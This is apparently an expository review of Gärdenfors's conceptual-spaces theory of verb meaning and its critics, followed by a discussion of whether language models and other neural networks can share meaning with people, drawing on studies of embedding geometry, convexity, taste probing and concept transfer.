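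A manner verb such as "wipe" leaves open what happened as a result, so a speaker can say without contradiction that someone wiped a table and didn't remove a single fingerprint. A result verb such as "clean" leaves open how the result came about. Someone can clean a bathtub by scrubbing it, by pouring bleach on it or, in an example from the linguists Beth Levin and Malka Rappaport Hovav, by saying a magic chant.

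The geometry also accounts for some relations between verbs. "Walk" is closer in meaning to "jog" than to "jump" because their patterns of force are more alike. The force patterns for marching are part of the region for walking, so anyone who is marching is walking. Many result verbs have opposites, such as "heat" and "cool", because a change along a dimension can usually go either way. Manner verbs rarely have opposites, since most express a complex pattern of forces with no natural reverse.

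"Climb" looks like an exception because it seems to combine upward movement with clambering. Warglien and colleagues reply that it requires only an upward force. A person can climb down a mountain because they still push themselves up against gravity as they descend. Krifka agrees and treats upward movement as a default that context can cancel. He cites computer game instructions in which "climb the well" means to climb down it. In Google's collection of digitised books, he found that "climb down" was more than ten times as frequent after 1910 as before 1850, while "climb up" became only slightly more frequent. The default may therefore have weakened. He is less sure about the German verbs *klettern* and *steigen*, which both describe movement against gravity but differ in how much effort it takes.

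Some common verbs don't fit the basic model. "Break" and "cut" describe a change in whether an object's parts are connected, and Warglien and colleagues say that "burn", "eat" and "melt" describe changes between domains instead of within one. They expect an extension of the theory could cover these verbs, but they don't provide one.

### Verbs that seem to express both

The paper opened the *Theoretical Linguistics* issue *Event Structure, Conceptual Spaces and the Semantics of Verbs* (2012), which also contained five commentaries and a reply. The most hostile commentary is Kracht and Klein's *Against the single-domain constraint*. They begin with Warglien and colleagues' explanation from learning, which is that children would struggle to learn a verb that covered both force and result because friction and other outside factors make the link between the two unreliable. They answer that if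 such verbs are merely hard to learn, languages should have few of them, not none. They add that the link is sometimes perfectly reliable, since a completed purchase always changes who owns the thing.

In their German examples, *drängen* (to urge) means that someone applied pressure, but not that it worked. *Dazu bringen* (to get someone to do something) means that it worked, but doesn't specify how. *Zwingen* (to force) and *überreden* (to persuade) specify both the method and the success. A speaker can say that diplomats unsuccessfully urged a man to leave, but not that they unsuccessfully forced him to. Nor can a speaker use *überreden* to say that a woman persuaded a man through years of silence, because the verb requires talking.

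"Buy" and "inherit" raise the same problem in English. Both express a result, a change of owner, but they differ in how it comes about. Buying requires a payment, while inheriting requires a will or the law of inheritance. Neither part of the meaning can be cancelled, since nobody can buy a bag for free or buy a house without a change of ownership.

In *Replies to comments*, Warglien, Gärdenfors and Westera (2012) argue that verbs of coercion always come with a second verb. In "Tim forced Tom to sell the car", "forced" expresses the manner and "sell" describes the result. This doesn't explain the contrast with "urge", which takes a second verb in the same way. If Tim forced Tom to sell the car, Tom sold it, but if Tim urged Tom to sell the car, Tom may not have sold it. The two sentences are otherwise the same, so the implication that Tom sold the car must come from "forced".

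Warglien and colleagues concede that "buy" involves both a manner and a result, but say that it combines two views of an event, the intended result and the way of achieving it. Kracht and Klein had already objected that buying need not be intentional, since a person can click "Buy now" by mistake or scratch their head at the wrong moment in an auction. Warglien and colleagues answer that these are later extensions of a verb whose original meaning included the intention. Even if they are right, "buy" still regularly expresses two views of an event, one in terms of its cause and one in terms of its effect, which the thesis was supposed to rule out.

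They also offer a weaker version of the rule, in which every verb has either manner or result as its default meaning but can acquire the other as a second meaning. This version fits "fry", which can describe what a cook does or what happens to the fish, but not "buy", which expresses both the payment and the change of owner in a single use. Warglien and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a test for which meaning of a verb is the default.

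Another commentator, Phillip Wolff, a psychologist with his own force model of causation, argued that "allow", "enable" and "block" involve both force and result. Warglien and colleagues reply that these verbs concern two opposing forces and so stay within the force domain. Kracht and Klein had anticipated this reply and asked in what sense one force overcoming another is not a result. Wilhelm Geuder suggested that an event might be constructed from many domains, as an object category is. Warglien and colleagues call the idea extremely interesting but do not develop it. If verbs could express such constructions, they would be more like nouns, and "buy" would no longer be puzzling.

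### One lap or two

The model has no separate dimension for time. Warglien and colleagues do without one even when they classify events by aspect, the linguists' term for how an event unfolds. They ask only whether the vector consists of several steps and whether it leads to a fixpoint, which here means a state that then doesn't change.

| | Several steps | One step |
|---|---|---|
| Leads to a fixpoint | build a bridge | realise an error |
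| Does not | walk | knock |

Kracht and Klein object that the model leaves out too much. It can't distinguish running once round a circular track from running round it twice, because both runs pass through the same points and produce no overall change of place. Krifka shows that language can reflect such differences. If Mary doubles back on her way from the station to the city hall, it can be true both that she "walked three kilometres", the length of the route, and that she "walked for six kilometres", the total distance she covered. Krifka proposes attaching a time to each end of every vector so that the model can distinguish two visits to the same place.

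Warglien and colleagues reply that the order of the steps is enough. They treat a path as a chain of small vectors and count how often it crosses the direction of the first one. Two crossings mean one loop back and forth, and four mean two loops. This answers the question about laps but not the one about speed, which Kracht and Klein also raised. A woman who runs three miles in an hour may cover one mile in the first half hour and two in the second, or one and a half in each, and the steps come in the same order either way. Warglien and colleagues concede that some verbs and adverbs need a time dimension. "Hurry" is an obvious candidate, and since it also concerns movement, it is another difficulty for the single-domain thesis.

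### From single events to kinds of event

When Oscar pulls the sledge, one force leads to one result. But a word like "jump" covers many jumps, so a theory of kinds of event has to relate a region of forces to a region of results. The 2012 paper noted in passing that it is complicated to say when such a mapping is convex. *From Actions to Effects* (Gärdenfors, Jost and Warglien, 2018) takes up the question and proposes three constraints on the mapping. The first is that larger forces lead to larger results, or at least not to smaller ones. The second is that small changes in force lead to small changes in the result. The third is that a force between two others leads to a result between theirs. A kind of event is then a mapping from a category of actions to a category of results that meets the third constraint.

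The constraints are rules of thumb with known exceptions. Someone who stretches a rubber band a little harder makes it a little longer, until it snaps. Allowing this exception gives "break" a place in the theory that it lacked in 2012, as a verb for a sudden jump from one state to another. It also explains why people can press strongly but not "break strongly", since a sudden jump has no degrees. The constraint on intermediate forces is a bigger problem. Gärdenfors and colleagues point out that in an ordinary Euclidean space of two or more dimensions it allows essentially only linear mappings, so they would have to restrict the geometry to make it useful.

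One study cited as evidence that verbs cover convex regions asked speakers of English, Polish, Spanish and Basque to name the movements in 34 video clips. When the researchers arranged the clips on a plane by similarity, walking, running, crawling and less usual movements such as leaping formed four separate convex regions. But the study counted two clips as similar when people gave them the same name, so clips with the same name would tend to end up together whatever the shape of the underlying concepts. A stronger test would measure similarity separately, for example by asking people to compare the movements without naming them.

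The new account is also hard to reconcile with the single-domain thesis. Gärdenfors and colleagues repeat that no verb covers both the force and the result. Yet they say that a jump implies both, and that people will call a movement a jump if its force and direction both lie between those of two other jumps. The use of "jump" therefore depends on both domains.

Gärdenfors (2024), in *Event structure, force dynamics and verb semantics*, makes the agent, which was an optional addition in 2012, one of the model's four basic components, alongside the patient and the two vectors. He uses force diagrams to give a single account of aspect, and applies the model to the role of goals and the distinction between manner and result. In his other 2024 paper, he still proposes that the meaning of a word in any class except nouns involves only one domain, but he now calls these proposals hypotheses.

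## Whether machines can share meaning with people

### Robots and the Semantic Web

Gärdenfors ended his book by discussing robots and the Semantic Web, and has since used the event model to design communication between people and robots. In *Robotic semantics based on conceptual spaces*, a lecture abstract from the Catholic University of Lublin, he builds sentence meanings out of an agent, an action, a patient and a result. He argues that this can serve as a general framework for such communication, and announces an implementation with iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child.

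The model suits robots because its force and result vectors can both correspond to something physical. If someone tells a robot to push a cup, the force vector can be a command to the motors in its arm. If they tell it to move the cup to the shelf, they specify the result and leave the robot to choose the force. The robot can then use its camera to check where the cup ended up.

The Semantic Web has no motors or cameras and relies on labels and the logical relations between them. A program can use these relations to work out that a terrier is a dog and therefore a mammal. The relations do not show that a terrier is more like a fox than like a whale, or that a stone lion shares only its shape with a real lion. A conceptual space would add similarity and a way of combining concepts, but someone has to supply each animal's coordinates.

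### Gärdenfors on language models

Neural networks can learn coordinates from data. In the BJKS Podcast interview *Peter Gärdenfors*, Gärdenfors places conceptual spaces between symbols, such as logical formulas, and neural networks, which work at a finer grain. He thinks researchers can train networks to generate the regions of a conceptual space. But he complains that nobody knows exactly what a network has learned, and that it needs thousands of examples to learn a word, while a child needs a couple.

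*Forgetting Our Way to Shared Meaning* (2026) draws the same contrast between children and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The contrast is less sharp than it was, because a trained model can often use an invented word correctly after reading one definition, though its training took a vast amount of text. Children also bring earlier learning to a new word, but they have heard far less language.

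Gärdenfors's fullest remarks on language models are in *Why AI won't take over the world* (Gärdenfors, 2024), his review of a book in which Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that machines will never reach general human intelligence. He writes that language models find complex patterns in sequences of words but do not understand what the words mean. Human language is mainly dialogue, which depends on the speakers' intentions, their expectations of each other and their memory of earlier conversations. Language programs have no intentions behind what they produce, and they cannot see the person they are talking to or hear her tone of voice. Parts of the review summarise Landgrebe and Smith, but Gärdenfors does not object to these points. He does object to their argument that the behaviour of most natural systems is too irregular for any computer to model. He thinks they are probably right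 but cannot prove it.

He also published a book in Swedish that year, *Kan AI tänka?* ("Can AI think?"). According to an undated Lund University interview, *AI lacks common sense*, he thinks chat systems merely simulate how people produce language. In his view, a two-year-old can understand why one person is waving and another is swatting a fly, while an AI system registers only two hand movements. He is more cautious in the book. Bergström (2025), in a review also titled *Kan AI tänka?*, reports that Gärdenfors thinks the question has no definite answer and sees no decisive argument that AI could or couldn't match people's general cognitive abilities.

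Some of the 2024 criticisms are now out of date. Gärdenfors wrote that a chatbot's answers become flatter as a conversation goes on because it loses track of the context. Current models can follow very long exchanges, and many process images and speech as well as text. His point about intentions does not depend on these limits.

### What the theory requires of a machine

It is unclear whether Gärdenfors's own theory supports his verdict on language models. We should ask separately whether a system's representations have the right geometry, whether their dimensions are tied to perception and action (grounding), and whether the system can take part in reaching agreement.

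Much in the theory supports the idea that machines can share meaning with people. Compatible conceptual spaces are enough for a meeting of minds, so a machine would not need a human space. Warglien and Gärdenfors also say that minds can meet over pure fantasies, so a system that has never perceived a horse is not excluded from a conversation about unicorns. The fixpoint argument applies to any two spaces that meet its conditions, whether they belong to people or machines.

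Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to recommend a light lunch. It suggests a pasta salad, she asks for something lighter, and it suggests a soup. She is satisfied, and another exchange would change nothing, so they have reached a fixpoint. If that is all a meeting of minds requires, she and the chatbot have achieved one about the meaning of "light".

But the theory also rests on joint attention, and a text-only system can't follow a person's gaze or have its own gaze followed. The chatbot also loses nothing if the soup is too light, whereas the woman goes hungry and has a reason to use the word differently next time. Developers do train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which gives the chatbots something like a payoff during training. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the positions in this debate partly by whether they attribute semantics to such chatbots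 or to language models in general.

The chatbot's representations can still be compatible enough with a person's for choosing a lunch. But if a meeting of minds requires both parties to believe that they understand each other, the chatbot must have that belief too, and we cannot tell from the geometry of its representations whether it does.

### Conceptual spaces and learned vectors

A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors resemble points in a conceptual space in that similar texts tend to lie close together, but a conceptual space also has interpretable dimensions grouped into domains. In a language model, training sets all the numbers, and nobody labels them or sorts them into domains.

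Researchers therefore look for directions in the space that behave like quality dimensions. They often find one by subtracting the vector of something that lacks a quality from the vector of something that has it. To score another item on that quality, they multiply its coordinates by the matching coordinates of the direction and add the results.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose vectors had only two coordinates, tracking sweetness and yellowness, with banana at (8, 9) and cucumber at (2, 1). A researcher who doesn't know what the coordinates track subtracts cucumber from banana, gets the direction (6, 8) and calls it sweetness. A lemon at (2, 9) then scores 6 × 2 + 8 × 9 = 84, while milk chocolate at (9, 1) scores 62, because the direction mixes sweetness with yellowness. *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert,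 2025) illustrates this risk with the same fruit.

Networks can learn separate domains if researchers specify what the domains are. Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022), in *The Conceptual VAE*, trained a network on simple pictures of coloured shapes, with labels such as "blue, small, circle, top". They reserved one dimension each for colour, size, shape and position, and compared each label only with its own dimension. The network learned to arrange the colours in the order of the spectrum. The study doesn't explain where the division into domains comes from.

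Another difference is that a concept in Gärdenfors's theory is a region, whereas a model's vector for the word "banana" is a single point, though language models have regions too. To choose the next word, a model gives each candidate k a score wₖ·x + bₖ, where x is the vector for the text so far, and the vector wₖ and the number bₖ are fixed in training. Word k scores higher than word j when (wₖ − wⱼ)·x + bₖ − bⱼ > 0. This condition is linear in x, like the one for two prototypes, so the vectors for which a given word scores highest form a convex region. The nearest-prototype rule is the special case in which wₖ = 2pₖ and bₖ = −|pₖ|² for each prototype pₖ.

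These regions contain the contexts that lead to a word, though, rather than instances of what the word names. The region for "Paris", for example, contains the text "The capital of France is" rather than a city.

### Convex regions inside networks

A linear final step guarantees convex regions, so convexity is informative only in a network's earlier layers. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) measured convexity throughout networks for images, speech, wrist movements, text and pictures of blood cells. They took networks that had learned general patterns from unlabelled data (pretraining) and trained them to recognise particular categories (fine-tuning). For text, they used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and about 18,000 newsgroup posts categorised by topic.

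One measure takes two items that the network puts in the same category and picks ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their vectors at some layer. The rest of the network then processes these points, and the score is the share that end up in that category. The other measure allows for curved spaces. It links each item to its ten nearest neighbours, finds the shortest chain of links between two items of a category, and counts how many items along it belong to that category.

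By both measures, categories were approximately convex in all five kinds of network, and fine-tuning generally made them more convex. On the measure based on chains, scores were far above the baseline for random labels, which would be about 5% with 20 categories. In *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), a university news article on the journal version of the study, the study's leader, Lars Kai Hansen, suggests that convexity might be a fundamental property that emerges as machines learn.

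Random labels are a weak baseline, however. Imel and Zaslavsky found that colour vocabularies that no language uses can be as convex as real ones, and the same may hold for arbitrary but compact groupings of images. Tětková and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned network more easily recognised categories that were more convex after pretraining. The correlations were 0.22 and 0.24, so convexity accounted for about 5% or 6% of the variation, although they call the association strong.

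The study is evidence only about geometry. A network can sort blood cells into convex regions without sharing the meaning of "platelet" with anyone. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question of compatible spaces. It reports a correlation in vision networks between convexity and how well a network's representations match human behaviour.

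Even when a machine's space matches people's well, the match can be partial. People see a terrier as similar to other dogs, but also as more similar to a trout than to a van. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) reports that a broad class of vision models captures this layered structure poorly. The researchers trained a teacher model on a small set of human similarity judgements, used it to generate many more, and fine-tuned the vision models on these. The models then matched people's judgements much better. People can apparently bring a machine's space closer to their own, much as adults do when they correct a child, and this should help them communicate with the machine if communication requires compatible spaces.

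Language models also resemble each other in how they represent concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared the spaces that different models form when they infer concepts from a set of examples, and found that large, well-trained models converge on a similar structure. This similarity would make it easier for two models to share meaning with each other, but it doesn't guarantee that either would do so with a person.

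### Knowing about taste from text

Perceptual dimensions are hard to learn from text because people seldom write down what everyone can see or taste. "Green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" because writers mention the colour mainly when it is unusual. Chatterjee and Schockaert (2023) raised this difficulty for earlier models in *Probing the Conceptual Space of ChatGPT and GPT-4*.

Kumar and colleagues tested a method that avoids the problem with the choice of examples. They used the model's vector for the phrase "a very sweet food" as the direction for sweetness, instead of subtracting the vector for cucumber from the vector for banana. They did the same for saltiness, sourness, bitterness, fattiness and umami, and compared the resulting rankings of 590 foods with people's ratings. They measured how often the model correctly picked, for example, the sweeter food from a pair, where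 guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The method scored 53.5% with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The vectors for descriptions lay in a different part of the space from those for particular foods. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 123 properties, such as "long river", so that the vector for each description moved towards the average of the vectors for seven examples, such as the Nile and the Amazon. They also trained it to rank rocks, smells and pieces of music, but not on the taste ratings. Accuracy rose to 72.6%, and nearly all the gain came from the training on descriptions and examples. This suggests that the model had already learned a good deal about taste from text, and that the training mainly made that knowledge easier to read out.

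The results were better for sweetness (77.1%) than for bitterness (60.6%). The model's sweetness scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.75 across all the foods, but it rated coffee with sugar much too high and cola too low. In a separate test on recipes, it relied too much on shared words, which could also explain its error on coffee. These are small models, so their scores don't show the limits of current ones.

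The study shows that text can supply part of the geometry of taste, but it is weaker evidence of grounding. In *Spaces in the Brain* (2016), Balkenius and Gärdenfors are interested in how regions of perception map to action. A person who tastes something bitter may spit it out, but a model's bitterness score leads to no comparable action. They also list taste among the perceptually grounded categories that are regularly convex. Kumar and colleagues tested the order of foods along each dimension, but not whether categories of taste formed regions.

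The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem in 1990. If symbols are explained only by other symbols, it is unclear how any of them could mean anything, just as nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. *Forgetting Our Way to Shared Meaning* presents Gärdenfors's semantics as an answer, since his dimensions are not themselves words. A language model's dimensions come from words, but the people who wrote those words had sensory experiences such as taste.

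This indirect connection may be enough for some purposes. Someone who has never eaten a quince can learn from a friend that it is sourer than an apple, and can use that to choose a dessert. But she has tasted apples and lemons, so she has an idea of what the friend means by "sour". A text-only model has learned everything about taste through words, as she learned about quinces. Harnad, in *Language writ large* (2025), denies that ChatGPT understands, but adds that nobody knows how it can do what it does.

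### Taking part in agreement

Networks with different spaces can pass concepts to each other. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, trained 100 pairs of networks, each with a teacher and a student, to judge whether a picture belonged to a given category. Each network learned to represent a category as a list of 20 numbers. The teacher learned all 100 categories, and the student learned all but one, such as "apple". The researchers then trained a third network to translate the teacher's lists into the student's, and used it to translate the list for the missing category. Using only the translated list, the students judged whether pictures belonged to that category with an average accuracy of 73%, against 50% for guessing.

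This supports the claim that communicators do not need identical spaces. The teachers' and students' spaces were only moderately alike, with a correlation of 0.35 between their patterns of similarity. But both networks worked from features extracted by the same kind of pretrained vision network, so they started with similar visual information. The exchange also went one way, with no means for the student to request clarification or for the teacher to detect a mistake and try again. The researchers also supplied a translator between the networks, whereas two speakers would have to work out the translation themselves.

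*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) describes an attempt at a similar transfer from a machine to people. The researchers searched for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They extracted vectors from the program and kept those that another AI system could learn and that did not appear in human games. For each one they chose prototypes, chess puzzles with the program's solutions, and gave them to top grandmasters to study. Gärdenfors thinks people learn concepts in much the same way. Chess also provides a board that both sides can examine and a result that shows whether an idea works. But the researchers, not AlphaZero, decided what to teach and when the lesson had succeeded.

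Some philosophers would say that a machine cannot take part in agreement unless it means something by what it produces. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with the right kind of intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have these. They reject the replies that a model can borrow its meanings by deferring to human speakers and that relations among its concepts are enough. Gärdenfors's 2024 remark about intentions suggests a similar view, and his account of pointing gives it some support, since the child who points wants something.

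The mathematical model of agreement, however, does not require either party to want anything, only that each party's state change in response to what the other says. A chatbot's state does change during a conversation, because each message becomes part of the text it works from. If it keeps no memory of the conversation, it starts the next one with its old use of "light", while the woman may use the new one with other people. Such a chatbot's conversations therefore do not help a community settle on a use of a word, although it can follow a use that is already settled.

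The maze game that Garrod and Anderson gave to students would be a better test than a one-way transfer, because each player needs the other's help and can see when a description has failed. Suppose a person used "row" for vertical lines of boxes and a language model used it for horizontal ones. If the model just copied the person's wording, they would seem to agree but move their markers to the wrong boxes. To communicate as Gärdenfors describes, the model would have to detect the mismatch and either ask about it or change how it used the word.
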